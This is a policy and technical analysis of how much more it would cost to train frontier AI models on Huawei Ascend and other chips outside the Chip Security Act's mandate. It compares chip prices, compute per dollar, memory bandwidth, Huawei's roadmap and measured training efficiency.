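# The cost penalty of training frontier AI models on Huawei Ascend and other accelerators outside chip mandates

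## Covered chips, uncovered chips and what the penalty compares

Companies train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialised processors, the best of which come from Nvidia and a few other firms subject to US law. Since 2025, members of Congress have tried to use that dependence for oversight by requiring exported chips to carry a governance mechanism, such as one that verifies a chip's location. Chips that Chinese firms design and make in China would not carry one, so an actor who wanted to escape the mechanism could train on Chinese hardware, above all Huawei's Ascend line, and accept worse chips. The cost penalty is the extra money, time and engineering this would take. Few actors will switch if the penalty is large, but if it is small, or if those most eager to escape can easily bear it, a mandate on US chips will mainly bind actors who would have complied anyway.

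### Accelerators and training runs

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original purpose). Huawei calls its Ascend chips NPUs (neural processing units).

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. It starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The cluster adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the error. Post-training usually takes less computing. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

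Pre-training and post-training load the hardware differently. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that reinforcement learning now spends most of its time generating answers. That work resembles inference (running a finished model), and separate copies of the model can do it in parallel. Pre-training requires the whole cluster to exchange updates at every step, so one slow or failed machine can hold up thousands of others. A weak chip can therefore be a tolerable substitute in post-training but a poor one in pre-training. A report that a model was "trained on Ascend" means little unless the reader knows which stage it refers to.

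Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters in use for each token and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network, and for these N is the active part. LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates about 48 billion per token. With 35 trillion tokens, Cunningham gets about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Had every parameter been active, the figure would have been about 33 times higher. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic and all of the communication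 between chips, so it gives an order of magnitude only. For scale, the 2023 US executive order on AI set its reporting trigger at 10²⁶.

A chip's peak compute is the highest speed it can theoretically reach, measured in FLOP per second, whereas total FLOP measures an amount of work. Peak compute is only meaningful for a stated number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Shorter formats need less memory and move less data, and a chip with circuits for them can usually do about twice as many operations per second each time the length halves. They also increase rounding errors, which can destabilise training. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, trains its models in FP8. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no native FP8 support, so DeepSeek has run its models on that chip by converting them to INT8, an eight-bit integer format. Huawei's newer 950 series does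 support FP8. Comparing an Nvidia chip's FP4 speed with an Ascend's BF16 speed would make the gap look far wider than comparing both chips in the same format.

A chip's arithmetic speed also goes unused while the chip waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked in layers beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can pass between the two each second. Bandwidth often limits inference, while training depends more on raw arithmetic. Memory capacity matters in training too. Meituan reported that memory was the main bottleneck for LongCat, on accelerators with less than the 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H800. When a model does not fit, engineers must split it across more chips, which then spend more time exchanging data.

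A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its label in nanometres no longer measures any one feature, but a newer node still packs more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per operation. Moving to a newer node depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and export controls keep the most advanced of these machines out of China. Huawei therefore has to use more silicon, more chips and more electricity to compensate for its manufacturers' older nodes.

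### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, is the mandate that makes the penalty matter in practice. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a closely similar version as an amendment to the House defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a "destination of concern", defined as any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other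 country the Secretary names.

Several quite different things would count as a mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic attestations, by a US-headquartered company or another entity the Secretary finds reliable, that every chip is accounted for;
- location verification by "ping", through secure software or firmware and a trusted server at a known place;
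- any other method that the Secretary judges able to show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

In the ping method, a server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025) reproduces the bill as introduced, which made location verification compulsory. Under the later text, Commerce could choose audits for one region and pings for another, so a chip can fall under the mandate without anyone tracking it electronically.

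Under the amendment, Commerce also may not read the law as directing it to require kill switches, geofencing or anything else that may hinder a chip's function, or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so a US laboratory training there would have no mandate to avoid. Firms that only fabricate chips for others are also exempt.

Successive drafts of the Chip Security Act have become looser. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the first deadline has moved from 180 days to a year, and that stronger "enhanced" mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, which gives owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The committee version that Rehman quotes called for mechanisms "to the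 maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's amendment instead ties them to the recommendations of a prior Commerce study, and makes it optional to report failed checks, which the committee version required. A looser mandate costs less to comply with, so it gives an actor less reason to switch chips.

Whether the technology is ready is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia staff had privately assured him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), but he has nothing in writing. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a licence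 to operate, checked before the chip could connect. That would give buyers a much stronger motive to leave US hardware than a location check, which shows where a chip is but not what its owner trains.

By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passage but was not law. Its backers had spent the year trying to attach it, the AI Overwatch Act (on chip sales to China) and the MATCH Act (on chipmaking equipment) to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to their inclusion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Negotiators had not yet released the final text of the defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation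 to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at no more than 65%.

### Which chips are covered

A covered chip is one that a mandate requires to carry a governance mechanism. An uncovered chip can be used to train AI but is not subject to any such mandate, because of who designs and makes it or when its maker sold it.

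The statutory wording differs slightly. The bill defines a "covered integrated circuit product" as any data-centre chip or computer in certain export-control categories, or anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". An Ascend could fit that description, but it would still carry no mechanism, because Huawei builds it in China for Chinese customers and the Commerce Department has no practical way to control the sale. Huizenga's amendment allows for this case with a clause on foreign products "not covered by the requirements of this section". The Secretary would have to assess every year how competitive such products are, and could waive the whole mandate if, among other conditions, they existed in sufficient volume and other export-control powers had failed to deal with them. Congress would receive a quantitative justification 30 days before a waiver, and an estimate of the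 cost penalty would have to be a large part of it.

The main uncovered families are these:

- Huawei Ascend, the largest Chinese line, which runs from the 910B and 910C to the 950 series.
- Cambricon, a specialist AI chip designer that shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025.
- Hygon, a maker of server processors that also sells accelerators.
- Kunlunxin, the chip business that grew out of the search company Baidu.
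- T-Head, the chip design arm of Alibaba.
- Moore Threads, a designer of general-purpose GPUs.
- Accelerators of any make, Nvidia's included, that reached their owners before a mandate took effect.

Smaller Chinese suppliers such as Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and Biren add to the stock of chips. A developer cannot easily combine all of these chips in one cluster, because the families differ in software, networking and number formats. Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several vendors' chips. Developers can use other makers' chips for experiments and inference, which frees a uniform Ascend cluster for the main training run.

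The status of the older Nvidia chips is the least stable in the list. Huizenga's text applies the duty when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a country, so on a plain reading it does not cover an accelerator already running abroad until the owner moves or resells it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies whose business is renting out accelerators) to adopt Fleet Intelligence, a program that can track processors for US government audits. A supplier's contract may therefore place some chips under a tracking mechanism before any statute does.

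### What the penalty is measured against

The cost penalty is the extra cost of doing the same training work on uncovered chips. It can be expressed as a ratio, the cost on uncovered chips divided by the cost of the option the actor gives up, or as the difference between the two in dollars. Both are needed because tripling the cost of a $1 million run adds only $2 million, while tripling the cost of a $1 billion run adds $2 billion. Cost includes chips, networking, electricity, buildings and engineers' time. Delay is reported separately, in weeks or months. Accelerators can be used for more than one run, so the cost of a run normally includes only a share of their price. If an actor has to build a cluster for one project and has no later use for it, the full cost of the cluster counts.

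The comparison also needs a definition of "the same training work." Meituan's engineers designed LongCat around their hardware, with features that shift some of the load from arithmetic to memory. Such changes can reduce the FLOP needed for training, but they take engineering work and may lower the model's quality. A cleaner comparison holds the FLOP constant and counts the engineering separately. It also has to specify whether it covers only the final run, which produces the base model, or the whole programme, including experiments and post-training. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's computing. In the same analysis, one Nvidia GB300 equals two to ten Ascend chips, depending on the measure.

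Actors that choose uncovered chips give up different alternatives. A company in the Gulf or South-East Asia that can get an export licence gives up a new Nvidia chip at the market price, with Nvidia's support and a mechanism attached. It will switch to uncovered chips only if the burden of the mechanism is greater than the cost penalty.

Other developers rent chips instead of buying them. A Chinese firm, for example, can pay by the hour to train remotely on Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad. Location verification does little to prevent this, because the chip is where its owner declared it to be. The AI Overwatch Act would be the obstacle, since Faisal reports that it contains language aimed at remote access from China. For a renter, the right comparison is between the hourly price of covered chips and the full hourly cost of uncovered ones.

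Smuggled chips are the third option, which the Chip Security Act is meant to close off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips are reaching China illegally (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Buyers of smuggled chips pay middlemen, get no support from the manufacturer and risk seizure or prosecution. This raises the cost of using smuggled chips, so the penalty for switching to Ascend is smaller for these buyers than for those who can buy openly.

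A mandate accounts for only part of the gap between Chinese and US chips. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, with no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). A January 2026 rule allows exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Blackwell, the next generation, remains banned, and the AI Overwatch Act would write that ban into statute for at least 18 months. Nvidia has stopped selling even licensed H200s to China. Beijing contributed to this, having both approved and restricted imports of the chips, according to Lawfare.

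Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training run costs 100 on Nvidia chips bought freely, 140 on smuggled ones and 250 on Ascend. For a developer who now relies on smuggled chips and cannot rent abroad, export controls have already added 40, and a mandate that ended smuggling would add another 110. A developer who has no supply of Nvidia chips and already trains on Ascend pays an extra 150 because of export controls and Chinese import policy, and the mandate adds nothing. A firm free to buy from Nvidia would pay the extra 150 only if it chose Ascend to avoid the mechanism. The mandate therefore adds anywhere from zero to 150, even though the cost gap between freely bought Nvidia chips and Ascend is the same in all three cases.

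## Price per unit of computing and of memory bandwidth

The 250 in that example was invented. Calculating a real figure for training on Ascend starts with the chip's rated speed and its price, and the price is much harder to determine. The table compares three Ascend chips with three generations of Nvidia chips. Speeds are peak compute in PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second), and memory bandwidth is in terabytes per second.

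| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Bandwidth | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2024) | 0.75 | none | none | 128 GB | 3.2 | about $26,000 (estimate) |
| Ascend 950PR (2026) | 0.49 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 | unknown |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 | $20,000 (assumption) |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 GB | 3.3 | $44,000 (original retail) |
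| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 2.5 | about 5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 | $40,000 (assumption) |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | – | – | about 35 | – | 22 | – |

The 950 figures are Huawei's own. Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, announced most of them in his September 2025 speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, before either 950 chip was on sale. The assumed prices, the B300's FP4 speed and Rubin's bandwidth come from Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The 910C figures and Nvidia's 16-bit speeds come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The B300's FP8 speed is calculated by doubling its BF16 speed, and Rubin's FP4 speed is inferred from Epoch AI's projections.

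Products can fall short of announced specifications. The Atlas 350, the first card with a 950PR, went on sale in March 2026 with 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). Its FP4 throughput is 22% lower and its bandwidth 12% lower than the chip's announced figures. The 950DT may also fall short. Huawei lists a 96 GB version as well, and Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that ship in 2026 to be that version.

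### What an Ascend costs

Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which it calls reasonable, though it says that no authoritative price exists. Its $40,000 price for the B300 is also a round number, but it is plausible because the price-performance that Blablová and Rahman give for the B200, the B300's predecessor, implies about $35,000.

The same table implies a price of about $26,000 for the 910C. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which contains 384 of these chips, reportedly sells for $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including networking. These figures roughly agree with each other and with the assumption for the 950DT.

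Huawei's revenue implies much lower prices. The company expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI puts production at 1.5 million chips in 2026 and 800,000 in 2025. Dividing revenue by production gives an average of $8,000 per chip in 2026 and $9,400 in 2025. The product mix could explain part of the difference, since half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs with cheap memory. But Epoch AI's 2026 mix also includes 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. At $26,000 and $20,000 apiece, these would bring in $17.6 billion, well over the $12 billion Huawei expects from all its AI processors.

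At least one of the inputs is therefore wrong. Huawei may sell to large customers at prices far below the published estimates. It may also install many chips in its own cloud, where they earn no chip revenue. The $12 billion figure was based on orders received by the spring, so later sales could raise it. Or Huawei may make fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips in 2025, and at 400,000 the average price would be about $19,000. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, so a range of $10,000 to $30,000 for the 950DT seems more justified than a single figure.

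### Compute per dollar

Epoch AI's comparison runs as follows. In FP4 the B300 performs 13.5 PFLOPS and the 950DT 2, a ratio of 6.75. Dividing each speed by its assumed price gives 0.34 TFLOPS (10¹² operations per second) per dollar for the B300 and 0.10 for the 950DT, so the ratio falls to about 3.4. In general,

gap per dollar = (B300 speed ÷ 950DT speed) × (950DT price ÷ B300 price)

and because the assumed Ascend price is half of Nvidia's, the gap per dollar is half of the gap per chip.

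However, an FP4 comparison overstates the B300's advantage for most training, which developers do in FP8 or BF16. The B300 is 5.4 times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, whereas the usual ratio is four and the 950DT's is a little less than four. Nvidia evidently added extra circuitry for FP4, which helps most when a finished model is answering users.

The next table repeats the calculation in each format, with the B300 at $40,000 and the 950DT at three possible prices. A value of 2.5 means a dollar spent on the B300 buys two and a half times as much as a dollar spent on the 950DT.

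| Measure | Gap per chip | 950DT at $10,000 | At $20,000 | At $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 compute | 6.75 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| FP8 compute | 5.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| BF16 compute | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

At Epoch AI's prices, the 950DT costs about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's chips per unit of training compute, well below the headline ratio of 3.4. Uncertainty about its price affects this ratio more than the choice of number format. If the revenue figures are more accurate and a 950DT costs around $10,000, its disadvantage nearly disappears. These ratios use peak compute, and Nvidia's more mature software usually keeps a larger share of its chips busy, so the gap in actual training speed is probably wider.

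The 950DT is barely on the market, and many developers who train on Ascend today have the 910C, which doesn't support FP8. A developer who would train in FP8 on a B300 has to use BF16 on the 910C, which widens the gap in computing to a factor of 6.6 per chip and about 4.3 per dollar at $26,000. Comparing different formats is fair here because the buyer needs to do the same training job on either chip.

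The 950 series can look like a step backwards when chips are ranked by total processing performance, as McGuire does. This measure, from US export rules, multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format. The 910C scores about 12,000 (752 TFLOPS × 16 bits) and the 950 only 8,000 (1,000 × 8). McGuire reads the drop as a possible sign that Chinese factories cannot make strong chips in volume, and Huawei did reduce the silicon in each chip. But for a developer who can train in FP8, the 950 is still a third faster than the 910C.

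Huawei has matched Nvidia on price-performance before. Blablová and Rahman compared the Ascend 910B, at ¥120,000 or about $16,000, with the H100 at its original $44,000, dating both chips to 2022. The 910B had 376 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and the H100 had 989, so both delivered about 22 billion operations per second per dollar. The comparison favoured Huawei because the H100 could double its speed by using FP8, which the 910B could not. The 910B's slower memory and links also made it less useful as models grew. By their figures, Nvidia later pulled ahead, with the B200 reaching 64 billion operations per second per dollar, 2.2 times the 910C's 29 billion. The 950DT, at $20,000, leaves that gap about the same.

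### Where bandwidth counts

Epoch AI finds that the B300 and the 950DT provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, 0.2 GB/s. The B300 moves 8 TB/s for $40,000, and the 950DT moves 4 TB/s for $20,000. At those prices, the 144 GB version of the 950DT also matches the B300 on memory capacity, at 7.2 GB per thousand dollars. How much equal bandwidth per dollar matters depends on how much arithmetic a job does with each byte it fetches.

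A chip's speed on a given job cannot exceed the lower of two limits:

speed ≤ min(peak compute, bandwidth × operations per byte)

A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory. In FP8, each parameter takes up one byte and requires about two operations per token, so serving a single user takes about two operations per byte read. At that ratio, the 950DT runs at 8 of its possible 1,000 TFLOPS and the B300 at 16 of 5,000, which leaves almost all the arithmetic circuits in both chips idle. Serving many users at once raises the ratio, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. With 100 users, it does 200 operations per byte, and the 950DT reaches 800 TFLOPS and the B300 1,600. In both cases, the B300 is twice as fast as the 950DT and costs twice as much.

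The 950DT reaches its peak FP8 throughput at 250 operations per byte (1,000 TFLOPS ÷ 4 TB/s) and the B300 at 625. Between those points, the B300's throughput keeps rising while the 950DT's stays flat. At 400 operations per byte, for instance, the B300 is 3.2 times as fast, or 1.6 times as fast per dollar. Above 625, both chips run at their peak, and the B300 delivers 2.5 times as much FP8 throughput per dollar.

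Pre-training sits mostly in that upper region. The text is already written, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter thousands of times for each read from memory. Blablová and Rahman identify exceptions in attention layers, where the model relates tokens to one another, and optimizer updates, which change every parameter after each batch. Both move a lot of data for little arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model sends only some of the tokens to each part of the network, so each parameter is reused less.

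Reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, might on paper cost no more in chips on Ascend than on Nvidia, while pre-training the same model would cost 2.5 times as much. A project that would have split its Nvidia budget equally between the two would then spend 1.75 times as much on chips overall.

Huawei has designed the two 950 chips around this difference. They contain the same processor, but the 950PR has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, half that of the older 910C. Xu presents the 950PR as a chip for recommendation systems and for "prefill", the first stage of inference, in which the model reads the user's prompt. Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens together, much as pre-training does, so low memory bandwidth slows it less. The 950DT is for training and for "decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer. Xu says both need high bandwidth to memory and between chips.

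The immediate reason was probably a shortage of HBM. Xu calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones and laptops, citing a purported photograph that shows the memory modules too far from the processor to be HBM. At the start of 2026 the main Chinese memory maker, CXMT, could produce LPDDR in quantity but very little HBM. By putting LPDDR-like memory in the 950PR, Huawei could sell hundreds of thousands of chips and keep its scarce HBM for the 950DT. The 950PR has the same computing power as the 950DT but 40% of its memory bandwidth. It is therefore a poor substitute in the later stages of training, when the model generates text, and a less poor one in pre-training.

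### Price and production cost

All of these ratios use prices, not production costs, and Chinese prices may be too low to reflect those costs. Blablová and Rahman report that less than half of the chips produced by SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei relies on, work, against about 90% at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's. They add that carrying the financial burden requires state support. Where a subsidy or a thin margin keeps an Ascend cheap, the buyer's cost penalty is smaller than the full penalty, and someone else, ultimately the Chinese state, pays the difference.

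Nvidia's prices distort the comparison in the other direction, because they include a large profit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a B300 costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, and that a 950DT costs $15,000 to make and sells for $20,000. The B300 then provides 2.5 times as much FP8 compute per dollar of purchase price, but 7.5 times as much per dollar of production cost. In this example, three quarters of the B300's price is profit, which makes the Ascend look competitive.

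Only the price matters to a company deciding whether to switch chips, but production cost matters to a government that wants to supply a whole industry. Production cost also limits how far each seller could cut prices in a price war. If buyers started leaving Nvidia to avoid a mandate, Nvidia could cut its prices and widen the penalty again. Halving the price of the B300 would double every ratio in the table. Huawei probably has less room to cut prices. Xu said in 2025 that the company plans to make its money in AI from hardware, which suggests it doesn't intend to sell chips at a loss for long.

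Prices also rise when chips are scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the 950PR rose about 20% as Chinese technology firms rushed to order it after the release of DeepSeek's V4 model. The same increase on a $20,000 950DT would raise the FP8 gap per dollar from 2.5 to 3.0. Demand from actors switching chips to avoid a mandate would also raise prices, so the penalty would be higher for a large group than for the first actor to switch.

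### The next generations

McGuire projected in December 2025 that Nvidia's best chip, then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Epoch AI's figure for 2027 is 17.5, which corresponds to 35 PFLOPS in FP4 for a Rubin chip and 2 PFLOPS for the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The 950 has half the FP8 speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 970, due in late 2028, will be the first Ascend to come near the B200 of late 2024.

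On 17 September 2026 Wang Tao, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced that the 960DT would come out three quarters earlier than planned and the 960PR one quarter earlier (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). The 2025 plan had a single date for the whole 960 series.

| Chip | 2025 plan | September 2026 | FP8 | FP4 | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | volume supply at year-end or early 2027 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
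| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2 | 4 or more | – |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 8 or more | 14.4 |

If the 960DT goes on sale early in 2027, the gap to Rubin in FP4 would be a factor of just under 9 for most of the year, half the projected 17.5 but still wider than today's 6.75. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the 960DT with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth. That is 2.4 times the 950DT's bandwidth, where Xu had promised a doubling. Rubin's 22 TB/s is 2.3 times the 960DT's bandwidth, so the bandwidth gap between the two companies is staying roughly the same.

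The length of Huawei's lag behind Nvidia therefore depends on the measure. The 960DT will only just match the H100's FP8 performance, more than four years after the H100 appeared. Its memory bandwidth will exceed the 8 TB/s that Nvidia first offered with the B200 a little over two years earlier.

Huawei's new roadmap improves inference more than training. The announced 960-series system has 4,096 chips and delivers 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8, according to *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026). That is about 2 PFLOPS per chip, no more than in the 2025 plan. The improvement is in FP4, where the 960PR will be twice as fast as expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026). A week after the announcement, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reported that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, up from the fourfold gain implied by the earlier plan,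 and that the updated designs favour low-precision formats. If the sevenfold target refers to FP4, the 970 would reach about 14 PFLOPS and pass the B300 about three years after the B300's release. Somala and Bye still estimate that Huawei is around four years behind overall.

Customers may also have to wait for chips after an early launch. At the September event, Huawei said its large 950 systems had entered commercial use at scale. But according to 母 (2026), in *华为开创AI时代计算架构*, Xu told reporters there that the 950DT systems, which are meant for training, were still in testing and that volume supply should begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. On that timetable, the 960DT would launch just as buyers were receiving their first large orders of the 950DT.

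Faster chips will not necessarily be cheaper per unit of computing. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, probably ready in time for the 970, to increase density by only 20%. Most of the planned performance gain must then come from putting more silicon in each package, which adds cost. Design changes that favour short number formats are cheaper, but they help training only to the extent that developers can train in those formats.

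Nvidia's future prices are also unknown. If Rubin costs less than about $104,000, it will offer more FP4 compute per dollar than a B300 does at $40,000. To stop Nvidia's advantage in FP4 compute per dollar from growing beyond 3.4 times, Huawei would have to sell the 960DT for about 39% of Rubin's price, whereas Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT sells for 50% of the B300's price. If Rubin sold for $60,000, the 960DT would have to sell for about $23,000, even though it has twice the computing power and memory of the 950DT.

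## Delivered training speed

A buyer pays for peak compute, but waiting and failures keep any training run from getting all of it. What a chip contributes over weeks of training is

delivered compute = peak compute × MFU × productive time

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a cluster's peak compute that does useful model arithmetic while it is training. Productive time is the share of elapsed time in which the cluster makes progress. The remaining time is lost to failures, restarts and saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which training can resume.

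A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 Ascend 910Cs would take 43 days at 30% MFU and 60% productive time. Each 910C has a BF16 peak of 0.752 PFLOPS and would deliver 0.135 PFLOPS under those assumptions. A B300 with a peak of 2.5 PFLOPS would deliver 0.9 PFLOPS at 40% MFU and 90% productive time, so 20,000 of them would finish the same run in a little over six days. The B300's peak speed is 3.3 times the 910C's, but its delivered speed in this example is about 6.6 times as high.

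The Nvidia percentages are close to Meta's for Llama 3 405B. Meta reported in 2024 that training the model on up to 16,384 H100s achieved an MFU of 38% to 43% and more than 90% productive time. The 30% for Ascend is Huawei's own figure for a large run. The 60% is an assumption, because estimates of productive time on large Ascend clusters are mostly guesswork. Cunningham uses 40% to 75%. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70% and raised utilization 1.5 times, but doesn't give a baseline for either figure.

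An Ascend cluster can be expected to spend a smaller share of its time on productive training than a cluster of stronger chips, even if each chip is just as reliable, because it needs more chips for the same work and so is interrupted more often. If a cluster runs for an average time T between interruptions and loses a time L at each, its productive share is about T ÷ (T + L). Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If each had cost 15 minutes, productive time would have been about 92%. A cluster with four times as many chips would stop every 46 minutes, and the same 15-minute loss would cut its productive time to about 75%. Engineers can shorten L on any cluster with faster restarts and more frequent checkpoints.

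### Tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 910C

*SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is the most detailed public account of training on Ascend. It describes post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 910Cs. The chips reached an MFU of 11.67% with the open-source recipe and 34.22% after the team reworked the software, so the same hardware did 2.93 times as much training in the same time.

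The team first profiled a training step and found that communication took up 52.2% of the time the chips spent executing operations. Nearly half of that communication time went to combining partial results from matrices split across several chips and to keeping several copies of the model in sync. Another 37% went to passing data between chips that hold successive layers, and much of this was spent waiting for the previous stage. Sending tokens to the right experts, which often takes up much of the time in models of this type, accounted for only 14.5%. The team attributes this low share to the fast links inside Huawei's CloudMatrix 384.

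Limited memory caused much of the communication. The 910C contains two processor dies, and the software treats each as a separate device with 64 GB. To fit the model, a simple configuration splits each matrix across four devices. The team reduced this to two in the attention layers and left each expert whole. It also moved the optimizer state, which is several times as large as the parameters, into the host computer's memory and ran the transfers while the chip was calculating.

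The other large loss was inside the chips. An Ascend processor has a matrix unit for multiplying tables of numbers and a vector unit for simpler element-by-element work. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on these units. The table shows some of the most time-consuming kernels in the profile and the share of each kernel's running time in which its arithmetic circuits were active.

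| Kernel | Share of computing time | Arithmetic active |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention, backward pass | 16.9% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | 12.8% | 52.5% |
| Matrix multiplication in the experts | 9.5% | 86.8% |
| Converting between number formats | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention, backward pass | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but the arithmetic is regular and matrix units handle it well. Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic by selecting a limited set of earlier tokens for each new one. The chip then has to locate those tokens in memory, collect them from scattered addresses and arrange them into blocks before it can multiply anything, and the matrix unit sits idle while this happens. Sparse attention took up about a quarter of all computing time, more than the two kinds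 of matrix multiplication together. DeepSeek designed the method to reduce the FLOP a model needs, but on the 910C the extra data movement offsets part of that saving.

Some of this waste was avoidable. Neighbouring tokens pick almost identical sets of earlier tokens, yet the original kernel fetched the set again for each one. Processing several tokens together made the backward pass 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. Because the kernel takes 17% of computing time, even the larger speedup saves only about 3% of the total. The team got larger speedups by merging chains of tiny operations. A single training step launched 206,503 kernels, 58% of which ran for less than 20 microseconds. Merging the operations in one activation function made its forward pass 8.9 times as fast.

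The 34% figure is a limited guide to a frontier run. The cluster had 1,000 chips, according to the Shenzhen government, as cited in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), while a large pre-training run would use tens of thousands. The team's published evidence of stability is an 800-step run of a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 128 processors. However, the work consisted of continued pre-training and fine-tuning on fixed text, which load the chips much as pre-training does, so the figure is more useful than an MFU figure from reinforcement learning would have been.

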